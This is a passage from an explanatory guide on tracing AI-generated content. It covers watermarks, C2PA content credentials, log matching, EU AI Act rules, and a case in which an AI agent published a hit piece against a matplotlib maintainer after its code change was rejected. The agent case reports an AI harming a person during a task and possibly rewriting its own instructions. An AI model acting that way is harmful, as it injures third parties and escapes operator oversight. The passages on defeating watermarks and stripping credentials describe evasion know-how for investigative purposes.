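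Editing quickly weakens a text watermark. Rijo reports that detection of OpenAI's watermark falls from about 80 percent to 17 percent after a quarter of the words change. In SynthID-Text, each word's scores depend on the words before it, so an edit also disturbs the scores of the words that follow. OpenAI's system may work similarly, which would explain the steep fall. A journalist who rewrites an AI-generated falsehood in their own words spreads the claim without the watermark.

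If a provider starts marking its model's output only after an incident, the detector also won't find anything the model released earlier, because that content is unmarked. Anthropic lists this among the reasons Claude's text may carry no detectable mark. For the same reason, when OpenAI's checking tool for images and audio finds no mark, it gives no verdict rather than ruling out OpenAI as the source.

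A positive result has limits too. Mistral warns that its detector may flag a whole document when only part of it is AI-generated, so a positive result can't show whether the model wrote the defamatory paragraph or the harmless introduction. Watermarks can also be forged. United Nations University describes how ETH Zurich researchers in 2024 put false marks from several earlier schemes on human-written text. A provider should look for the passage in its own logs before it accepts blame or suspends anyone.

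Those logs are also the only way to identify a user of Claude. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. The detector can link a threatening letter to Claude, but finding the account means searching stored conversations for the letter's text, if those conversations still exist. This design protects people who use Claude to write about their health or their employer, but it also protects the person who generated the threat.

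### The dispute over marking text

Text is the most disputed part of mandatory marking. The think tank CEPA points out that California requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. The EU requires text to be marked too, and Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 drew immediate criticism.

A watermark need not make writing worse, because models already choose at random among good candidate words and the watermark only changes where the randomness comes from. Anthropic compares it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The players wouldn't notice, but someone who knew the digits could recognise the game afterwards. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the opposing argument that influencing the choice of words must make writing worse, because a model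 should always choose the word that best fits the meaning and tone.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code. She says quality suffers only in very short texts, which is the reason for the 200-token threshold. Bontcheva is defending rules she helped write, and Google ran the Gemini test on its own product, but the critics have offered no measurements showing a loss of quality. The reduced variety between answers is a real drawback, though a reader who sees only one answer won't notice it.

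The objection about editing is stronger. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complains that Claude can mark an email it only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a fully AI-written article can appear without a label. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who draft a release themselves and ask Claude to tidy it up. CREATe, a university research centre, answers that the Act neither requires nor forbids a watermark for standard editing.

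Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas will rarely be detectable. This fits how the tournament works, since a model copying a sentence has almost no choice about the next word. But this limit doesn't help someone who asks for a heavier rewrite, or an author who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the English version carries a full watermark even though the ideas and argument are the author's.

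In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that a watermark reduces every kind of AI use to a yes or no and gives people who dislike AI a way to accuse others of cheating. Anthropic acknowledges on its website that a detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, but United Nations University doubts that a professor or hiring manager will read that warning before acting on a result. Restricting who can use a detector reduces the risk of false accusations but leaves the public unable to check content. Byrne reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) that Scott Aaronson, who proposed this type of watermark in 2022, was pleased that the law passed but disappointed by the lack of effective public detectors.

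Masnick also considers the fear of deepfakes overblown. That is hard to accept after Grok produced millions of sexualised images in January 2026. His argument is mainly about deception, though, and a text watermark would not have helped with those images.

Masnick's argument is stronger when he questions why Anthropic marks text worldwide to satisfy a European law. Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Masnick replies that websites restrict services by country all the time, and two months later OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU. Limiting a watermark by region is harder when text reaches readers through other companies' software, because the provider may not know which country the reader is in. OpenAI lets its API customers decide whether to mark their text. This avoids unnecessary marking, but OpenAI's watermark detector can't recognise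 text from customers who never opt in.

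## Reading content credentials, the signed record attached to a file

A watermark can hold little more than the name of the company whose model made a picture. A content credential is stored in the file alongside the picture, so it can also list the tool, the date and any later edits. Camera makers and newsrooms use the same format for real photographs. The main weakness of a content credential is that anyone can delete it without altering the picture.

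### What the record contains

The standard's name for one such record is a manifest. Suppose a company's image generator makes a picture and attaches a manifest to it. C2PA (2026) sets out the parts in its technical specification:

- Assertions are statements about the file, for example that an AI model created it, or that someone later cropped it.
- One assertion has to contain a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes. Changing a single byte produces a completely different code, whereas a perceptual hash would barely change.
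- The claim lists all the assertions, with a hash of each one.
- The company signs the claim with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
- A certificate links that public key to the company's name. A separate organisation, a certificate authority, issues it.
- The trust list is not in the file. It names the certificate authorities that C2PA accepts, and the software that checks credentials keeps a copy.

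Together, these parts make edits detectable. If someone repaints a face, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. They could replace that hash, but then the assertion wouldn't match the claim. If they also change the claim, the signature fails, and they can't produce a new one in the company's name without its private key. They can still delete the manifest and attach another with their own signature.

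The signer does not vouch for every statement in the record. C2PA separates assertions the signer makes from those the software gathered elsewhere, such as details a user typed in. A reader who sees only the signer's name could easily attribute both kinds to the signer.

When someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program normally keeps the old manifest and adds a new one with a new hash, so only the newest hash should match the current file. An investigator may care more about the oldest manifest because it names the image generator.

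### What a check can find

Software called a validator checks the credential. It looks for a manifest in the file or at a linked address, checks the signature, and tries to trace the certificate to the trust list. It also checks dates and recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the file.

| Result | What the validator found | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Everything matches, and the certificate traces to the trust list | The named signer signed this record for this file |
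| Valid, but signer not trusted | Everything matches, but nobody on the trust list stands behind the certificate | Somebody signed the record, perhaps under an invented name |
| File altered | The file doesn't match its hash | The file changed after signing, or the record belongs to another file |
| Record altered | The signature or an assertion's hash doesn't match | The record is unreliable |
| Absent | There is no manifest | Nothing about the file's origin |

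Compressing a picture to save space changes most of its bytes, so a harmless re-save fails the credential check just as a swapped face does. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the original from the provider's logs.

A missing credential is even less informative, because the standard does not protect against someone removing the manifest completely, as C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance.

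Validators can also give different results for the same file. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested several widely used validators in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) and found images that one reported as valid and another as invalid. They attribute this to gaps and loose rules in the specification, and to a certification programme that relies largely on companies' reports about their own products. An incident log should therefore include the validator's name and version along with the result.

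### A valid signature on a false picture

A trusted result shows who signed the record, but not that the picture, or even the record, is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a signature certifies which key signed the metadata and that it has not changed since.

A content credential can be valid even when the file's caption is false. Suppose a man generates a picture of a politician taking a bribe, and the generator attaches an accurate record that AI made it. If he posts the file with the caption "leaked photo", the credential stays valid. OpenAI warns users of its checking tool that a positive result confirms that OpenAI's tools generated the image, but not that it is accurate, unedited or shown in the right context.

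A fake can also acquire a genuine signature if someone displays it on a screen and photographs it with a camera that signs its pictures. A detector might still find the AI company's watermark in the new file. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a disagreement between watermark and signed history as a concrete reason to investigate.

Some details shown beside a valid result may be unprotected. The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash, partly so that people can remove private information later. Golaszewski and colleagues used this to change the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced the time-stamp on a signed image without being detected. After a model fault, a provider may use the date to decide whether a picture belongs to the incident, so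 it should check the date against its own logs.

### How Nikon withdrew its credentials

The issuer of a certificate can revoke it by declaring, before it expires, that nobody should rely on it any more. The best-known example in photography began on August 27, 2025, when Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations.

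The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw within days. He used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it to sign a picture from a camera that had no certificate. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the notice Nikon then emailed to registered users. Nikon had confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service, and was now invalidating every certificate it had issued since the launch.

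According to the notice, the credentials on images that photographers had already signed "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied even to genuine photographs, because a forged image could carry the same kind of signature. The revocation didn't change the files, which kept their signed records, so a viewer would learn of the problem only if the validator checked whether the certificate had been revoked.

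Validators didn't check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced the check, his forged images failed it, as they should, but Nikon couldn't make other companies' tools run it. Nikon also couldn't immediately stop every camera from signing images. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a Z6III with a certificate kept signing until its owner reconnected it to Nikon's online service. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. Months later, they found that Adobe's validator still reported the signature on a forged image as valid. A second tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

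C2PA made the online check optional because the query can reveal to an observer which file somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could instead download a full list of revoked certificates, which would reveal less. C2PA's specification rules out such lists on the grounds that downloading one from every issuer can take a long time. This objection is fair for a phone checking each picture in a feed, but weak for a newsroom or court examining a single file.

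The standard lets signing software protect a file from a later revocation by attaching a trusted time-stamp and a statement from the issuer that the certificate was valid at that moment. This works well if someone steals a key on a known date, because files signed earlier can still be trusted. It would not have solved Nikon's problem, because the flaw was there from the first day and forged files could have carried the same time-stamps and issuer statements as genuine ones.

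An AI provider that loses control of its signing key would have to decide whether to revoke the certificate. Revoking it would discredit every image signed with it, including harmful ones that investigators still need to trace. Using a different certificate for each product or month would reduce the number of images affected.

A manifest without a trusted time-stamp also stops being valid when its certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Responders should run the check on the day they save a file and keep the result with it.

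### What survives an upload

In October 2025, journalists generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it had a content credential, and posted it to eight social platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credential, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. The test used a single clip, so it can't establish a failure rate, but chance is unlikely to explain all eight removals.

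Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It measured whether platforms labelled AI content, not whether they kept the credential. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and 169 of them (33 percent) received a correct label. Pinterest did best with 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

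Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos it made using Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains many of the misses. IPTC's older photo metadata has a field that can also declare a picture AI-generated.

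| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Which signals it picked up |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Meta's IPTC field and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's content, but not Meta's IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's IPTC field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | The IPTC field, but apparently not C2PA |

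Most of these failures are systematic. LinkedIn recognised everything from two companies and nothing from the third, so it would score about two thirds if each company supplied a third of the material. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of metadata. If they did, and platforms read both, many of the gaps would close without new technology.

A label is useful to viewers but not to an investigator who downloads the file and finds no record in it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without displaying it. It is therefore worth asking a platform whether it kept the original upload or the details it read from that file.

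The record can disappear even before the upload. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found in a quick test that Sora's download button kept the record, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. In a separate test, Indicator found that saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere was enough to remove the metadata. A missing credential is therefore poor evidence that somebody tried to hide something.

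### Finding a stripped record again

Removing a manifest from one copy does not destroy other copies of the manifest. A provider can keep one in a manifest repository, a database that others can search. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a method by Collomosse and Parsons for getting from a stripped picture back to its record:

1. Before releasing the picture, the provider adds an invisible watermark that carries a short identifier. It also stores the signed manifest, which includes the picture's fingerprint.
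2. An investigator finds a copy without a manifest, and a detector reads the identifier from the watermark.
3. A shared register gives the address of the manifest with that identifier.
4. Software computes the fingerprint of the copy and compares it with the one in the manifest.

The last step is there because someone could transfer the watermark from a harmless picture to an abusive one. The fingerprint in this method is a row of numbers from a neural network, and the two pictures match if

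‖φ_q − φ_ref‖₂ ≤ R

Here φ_q is the fingerprint of the copy, φ_ref is the stored one, and R is the largest distance allowed between them. The developers train the network so that compression or a small crop changes the fingerprint very little and a change in content changes it more. A larger R accepts more damaged copies but also more forgeries.

The identifier needs to be short. The standard identifies a manifest by a 128-bit number, which would leave only 8 bits of the 136-bit message in Google's image watermark for correcting errors.

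Searching the repository for pictures with similar fingerprints can also find the record without a watermark. This is less certain, because two different pictures can have similar fingerprints. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) rates the possible combinations of matches. If the attached record doesn't match the file but the records found through the watermark and fingerprint both do, it rates the match high and says someone may have replaced the attached record. If only the record found through the fingerprint matches, it rates the result low and calls it a possible match.

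A compressed copy fails the ordinary check even when its record is correctly recovered, because its bytes still differ from the original's. The investigator can say that the copy appears to come from a recorded original, but not that it is unchanged.

The method also works only if the provider prepared for it before releasing the picture, and there may be no single place to search. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) notes that C2PA's list of approved methods contains only one open-standard fingerprint covering several types of media. Nearly all the others belong to proprietary services.

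### When the record names a person

Content credentials can identify journalists as well as image generators. In July 2026 the human rights group WITNESS published a report on this danger, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one of the report's scenarios at length.

A documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country during setup. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

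The report has seven such scenarios, and around thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026). Constructed scenarios illustrate how exposure could happen but don't measure how often it does. This one is plausible, though, because it requires only a bad default, without an attacker or a technical failure.

C2PA defends the standard by saying that it doesn't require anyone to identify themselves. Its *Due Diligence Actions* points to anonymous and pseudonymous signing, and to redaction. When someone makes a new version of a file, their software can remove a statement from the old manifest and note in the new one that it did so, and what type of statement it removed. Nobody may redact the edit history or the file's hash. A news editor could therefore delete a source's location before publication, and readers could still check the rest.

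These options protect only people who know about them. The filmmaker did not know that the record contained her name, and redaction can't help once she has sent the original. Software companies could prevent cases like hers by leaving identity out of the record unless the user adds it.

A hostile government is harder to deal with. WITNESS warns that a state could make journalists register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to the specification. Making the identity fields optional doesn't protect journalists if the law requires them to be filled in. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores ways for a photographer to prove that they work for a news agency without the agency being able to tell which photographer signed, so nobody could force it to reveal the name. A government could still ban anonymous signing.

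For AI-generated images the conflict is easier to resolve, because the file needs to identify the provider, not the user. The provider can put a random number in the manifest and keep the link to the user's account in its own logs. As long as those logs exist, a court could order the provider to disclose the user's name, but a stranger who downloads the image couldn't read it. According to IPTC, the EU's code of practice for AI companies also encourages them to keep privacy-sensitive details separate from the AI marking.

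## Tracing a copy or a post to the system and operator behind it

Many suspect files have no manifest when they reach an investigator, so tracing them usually takes several checks. It makes sense to start with checks anyone can run on the file itself and end with those that need a company's private records or a court order.

| Check | Who can run it | The most it usually establishes |
|---|---|---|
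| Signed record | Anyone who has the file | The provider, the time and sometimes the model version |
| Watermark | Anyone the provider allows to use its detector | The provider |
| Match against stored outputs | The provider | The session and the account, if the log still links them |
| Account and network records | Platforms, email companies and internet providers, often under a court order | A person, or the customer whose connection they used |

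The fake nude from the invented case at the start is now on a forum abroad. The forum compresses uploads, so the picture has lost its signed record, but a detector still finds the image generator's watermark, and the woman in the picture learns which company to contact. Staff there compare the picture's fingerprint with those of their stored outputs to find the session and account that produced it. If the man gave a false name, the company may still have his email address and the network address he connected from. The email company and the internet provider can connect those to a customer, but a network address may identify only a household or an office.

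Investigators should secure the records in roughly the opposite order, because routine deletion can destroy logs within weeks, while a watermark lasts as long as the picture.

### Matching a text against the provider's logs

A provider that keeps its model's outputs can search them for a suspect text, even if the text carries no watermark. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed this method for finding text that somebody had reworded to escape detection. It has four steps:

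1. The provider stores every output. It can also store an embedding of each one, a row of numbers that represents the text's meaning.
2. When a suspect text comes in, the software computes its embedding in the same way.
3. It compares that embedding with all the stored ones and keeps the highest score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match.

The score is

score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

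where y′ is the embedding of the suspect text and yᵢ is the embedding of stored output number i. An exact copy scores 1, and a paraphrase scores somewhat less. Lowering the threshold catches heavier paraphrases but also flags more human writing that happens to resemble something in the log.

Krishna and colleagues also tried a simpler search with BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They then scored the best match by its word overlap, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. If a 100-word post shares 80 words with a 120-word output, the score is 160/220, or 0.73.

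The researchers tested both ways of searching the log on long answers from three language models, which they paraphrased with a model they had built. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the heaviest paraphrasing reduced detection of an early text watermark from 100 to 55.8 percent on answers from the smallest model, GPT2-XL. Searching the log by embedding still found 87.7 percent of those answers, and searching by shared words found 97.8 percent. Searching by shared words probably did better because a paraphrase tends to keep names, numbers and technical terms.

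That log held only 3,000 answers. In a larger test, the researchers searched by shared words as the log grew from one million to 15 million outputs. The share of paraphrases they found fell from 98.3 to 97.3 percent for text modelled on books, and from 90.0 to 80.4 percent for text modelled on Wikipedia. A popular service can produce 15 million outputs in a few days, so a search of all its past outputs would find a smaller share. But after an incident, the provider only has to search the outputs from the fault window.

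Log matching can work on posts that are too short for a watermark detector. The search found under a quarter of paraphrased passages of 20 tokens, but the rate rose steeply with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens.

A determined person can still defeat log matching by paraphrasing or translating the text. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a later test in which five successive rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of log matching by 75 percent. Translation should defeat a search by shared words almost completely, since it leaves few words unchanged. Most people who repost a falsehood don't go to this trouble, but someone running a deliberate smear might.

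A log match also doesn't prove that the model came up with the text. If a journalist asks a chatbot to proofread an article, the log will contain a near copy of the journalist's own work. Somebody could also make another person's post look AI-generated by pasting it in and asking the model to repeat it. Staff should therefore read the prompt, if they still have it, as well as the output, and check whether the text was online before the log entry. Unlike a watermark score, a log match gives them two texts to compare.

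Storing a model's outputs for later searches is cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would take up five terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then, but privacy is a harder problem than storage. To trace a defamatory article that surfaces after six weeks, a provider would have to keep everyone's outputs for at least that long, including those from conversations about illness or divorce. Keeping only the embeddings would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it, because an embedding still shows roughly what a text was about.

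A public search tool could also expose private information. Krishna and colleagues warn that it would let anyone check whether the model had ever given a particular response. Someone could type in guesses about a neighbour's medical results and see which one matched. Allowing only the provider's incident staff to run searches, and only on reported items, would mostly remove this danger, but outsiders would then have to trust the provider's answer.

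Log matching is also impossible for a model that people download and run themselves, because the provider never sees the outputs.

### What EU law makes providers supply

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format, so that it is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The mark doesn't have to identify the session or person behind the output, so any help the law gives with tracing is a by-product.

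The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems. An amending law called the AI Omnibus gave providers until December 2 to bring older systems into line, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Also on December 2, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The ban gives the woman in the invented case a stronger reason to find out whose system made the picture.

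The Act leaves the technical details open. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a company can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but some of its measures bind signatories.

| Measure | Status for signatories | Use in tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, time-stamped metadata recording that AI made or altered the file | Required where the format can carry it | Leads to whoever signed the record |
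| Names of the company and AI system, and the model version | Optional | Narrows the search to one product or version |
| Invisible watermark | Required, except in very short text | Leads to the provider after the metadata has gone |
| Fingerprints or logs of outputs | Optional | Can lead to a session |
| Free detector | Required, though the company may limit text checks to verified experts | Lets outsiders check without the company's help |
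| Detection that works across companies | Required by February 2, 2027 | Shows which company's detector to use |

Logging is the only measure in the table that could trace content to an individual session. The first draft of the Code required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields, but the final version makes both optional. A signatory that keeps a log must limit it to outputs, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. Under the Code, none of this creates a general duty to keep prompts.

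These limits protect millions of people who have done nothing wrong. But under them, a company with a log built strictly to the Code could confirm that its system wrote a threat without being able to identify the account that requested it. The person who requested it might also have been able to switch the logging off. The company would have to identify the account from its billing or security records, which the Code's logging measure doesn't require it to keep.

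The rules on detectors are more useful to investigators. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, regulators and the police get unlimited free checks. Everyone else does too, but a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge them for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. A detector must show whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. The incident log should include the signed copy of the result that a detector must also supply on request, which gives a hash of the file, the detector's identity and the time.

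Uploading an intimate picture to a detector gives another company a copy. The Code therefore requires signatories to delete the picture as soon as the check is over and not to use it for anything else. It also encourages them to accept a code derived from the picture instead of the picture, where technically possible.

Companies may replace a detector only with one that is at least as good and still recognises older output. A company that built its own detector must give it to the authorities if it closes. Without that rule, a bankruptcy could make years of marked images untraceable.

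As of early December 2026, anyone can use OpenAI's detector. It checks one image, audio file or PDF at a time for content credentials and SynthID watermarks, and other companies' software can use it through an API. It recognises only files that passed through OpenAI's tools, so a picture from Google's image generator will give no result. It also doesn't accept pasted text, so a forum moderator can't use it to check a suspicious paragraph.

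IPTC points out that fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each company's checker in turn. This is slow and produces false matches. Suppose an investigator runs an unmarked photograph through 30 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly reports a match is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is about 3 percent.

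The Code gives companies several ways to avoid this problem by February 2027. They can adopt a common access method that routes a query to the right detectors, mark content with a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use, run a shared detector, or use an equally effective alternative. A signpost would prevent most of the false matches in the example, because the investigator would run one detector instead of 30. According to Freshfields, the second draft of the Code would have required a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video, but the final version makes it one option among several. A mark that anyone can read is easier for an abuser to find and remove, so companies will still need the hidden mark.

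By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, the provider of Grok, is not on the list. Article 50(2) still applies to xAI in the EU, but the company has not committed under the Code to offer a free detector or to connect it with anyone else's.

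### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers review the code changes that strangers propose on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nobody could find out who was running the agent until its operator chose to come forward.

An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human contributor. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a 1,100-word blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

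The easy part of tracing the account was recognising that it belonged to an agent. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noted crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile. These suggested OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, whose users favour crustaceans. The agent's website also described it as an AI. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Weiss reports that Shambaugh told the magazine *Actuarial Review* he had been lucky in this, because other agents may not identify themselves and their writing will become harder to recognise.

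Finding the operator was much harder. The attack was a blog post, so it had no signed record, and in February 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI watermarked text. The only remaining lead was the account, and Shambaugh used his blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, to ask for help analysing when the account had been active.

A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public activity from GitHub. In his third post, Shambaugh reported that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. No human works like that, so the record is good evidence that software was running the account. It is weaker evidence about the attack, which took an hour or two, because a person could have stepped in for that long. Shambaugh also looked at what times of day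 the agent was most active, which might have hinted at where the operator lived. But the agent was mostly answering other people, so the pattern seemed to reflect when American users were active.

The agent's own statements didn't settle who was behind it. In one comment, it referred to guidance from its operator but also said it had deployed itself. Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the case, but their safety filters often ended the conversation. Commenters on his post blamed people who had filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes Claude stop. Anyone who uses AI tools to investigate an incident could run into the same problem.

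Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested a way to prove they were the operator. The person would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that they controlled the account without revealing their name, and would expose false claims.

Six days after the attack, the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh quotes it at length in his fourth post. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and usually sent it messages of five to ten words. When it told them about a comment on its work, they typically replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading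 it before publication.

The statement came with the agent's "soul" document, a plain-English file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted without instruction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human posed as an agent. The evidence for the first explanation is that the agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could, and that the writing differed from the operator's, even in the shape of the apostrophes. The evidence against it is that the operator was anonymous, had a motive to play down their role and could have invented the soul document. The odds are one victim's judgement,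 but he sets out the evidence on each side, and nobody else has better records.

The AI companies' logs could have helped, but the operator had switched the agent between models from several providers, and each provider received only the requests sent to its own models. One might have seen the agent's research on Shambaugh, another the draft of the attack, and a third only routine bug fixes. No single company had the full picture, as Shambaugh puts it, so none was well placed to notice a campaign against him.

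Log matching might still have worked for the post itself, since its 1,100 words are far more than the method needs. But Shambaugh didn't know which providers to ask, and his follow-up posts don't mention any provider searching its logs. If the operator had downloaded the model, no provider would have had a log to search.

The best evidence was on the operator's server. After coming forward, the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and the server it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). This stopped the agent, as Shambaugh had requested, but destroyed the files that could have shown who wrote the soul document and whether anyone approved the attack. The operator could have stopped the agent just as well by revoking its access to GitHub, and kept a copy of the machine as evidence. Shambaugh had asked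 GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so the public record survived.

The operator's name is still unknown to the public. Shambaugh found some clues to their location and background but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. He told Weiss that going further would mean subpoenaing GitHub for an email address, then Google, and so on until something led to a person. He may not have been able to get a subpoena, since one normally requires a legal claim. Although his blog calls the post defamatory, he told Weiss that he didn't consider it libellous.

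### Identifiers for agents

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design agents that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). MJ Rathbun's website already disclosed this, so the requirement would not have filled the gap. Shambaugh needed to trace the agent to someone responsible for it. He has called for rules on operator liability and traceable ownership, with a duty on platforms to enforce them.

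Alan Chan and colleagues, in their 2025 paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which also discusses rollbacks, propose giving each agent an identifier with attached information that others can look up, and binding the agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company. Together, these would work like a car's number plate, which lets a witness report a driver without knowing the driver's name.

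On GitHub, the operator could have registered the agent with an identity service, which would have checked a passport or company record and issued an identifier and a signing key. The agent would have signed each code proposal and comment, and GitHub would have displayed the identifier beside them. Shambaugh could have sent a complaint through the service on the first day, and the service would have passed it to the operator without revealing their name. If the operator ignored it, GitHub could have suspended every account with that identifier, and a court could have ordered the service to disclose the name. The identifier would still have led to the operator if the agent switched between AI providers, because it belongs to the operator and not to any model.

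People who intend harm won't register their agents. Shambaugh himself points out that OpenClaw is open source and can run on open models, so no central company can impose a rule on everyone who uses it. Platforms could refuse agents without an identifier, but an unregistered agent could then pose as a human. To prevent that, platforms would have to verify their human users too, and whistleblowers and pseudonymous programmers would lose their anonymity along with abusers. Identifiers therefore look more promising for tracing careless operators than malicious ones. MJ Rathbun's operator, if the statement is true, was careless but also cautious enough to keep the agent's accounts separate from their own.

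An identifier also can't show who decided on an action. If somebody stole the signing key, or hid instructions in a web page that the agent reads, the identifier would still point to the registered operator. It also wouldn't have settled Shambaugh's question about whether the operator ordered the attack. Answering that would require a record of the operator's messages and of every change to the agent's instructions, stored where the operator can't delete it.

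An identifier also may not keep referring to the same agent. An agent can rewrite its own soul document, and Shambaugh argues that an agent with a different core personality is a different entity. A certificate that an agent passed a safety test last month would mean little if the agent has since changed its instructions. Tying the identifier to the operator avoids this problem for complaints and lawsuits, but anyone relying on the certificate would also need to know which version of the agent passed.

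Whoever runs the register could shut an operator out of every platform that requires an identifier, and might be able to see where each agent is active. Competing registers would spread that power, as competing companies do for web addresses, but operators with something to hide would choose the register with the weakest checks.

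## Asking platforms to take content down

Even when it's known whose model made a picture, only the forum hosting the picture can take it down. Somebody usually has to ask first, because platforms don't check most posts for legality before they appear. Since May 2026, US law has let the woman in the invented case require a social network to delete the fake nude within two days. That law covers only intimate images. People harmed by other kinds of AI output, such as a false accusation, have slower procedures or none at all.

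### What a request must contain

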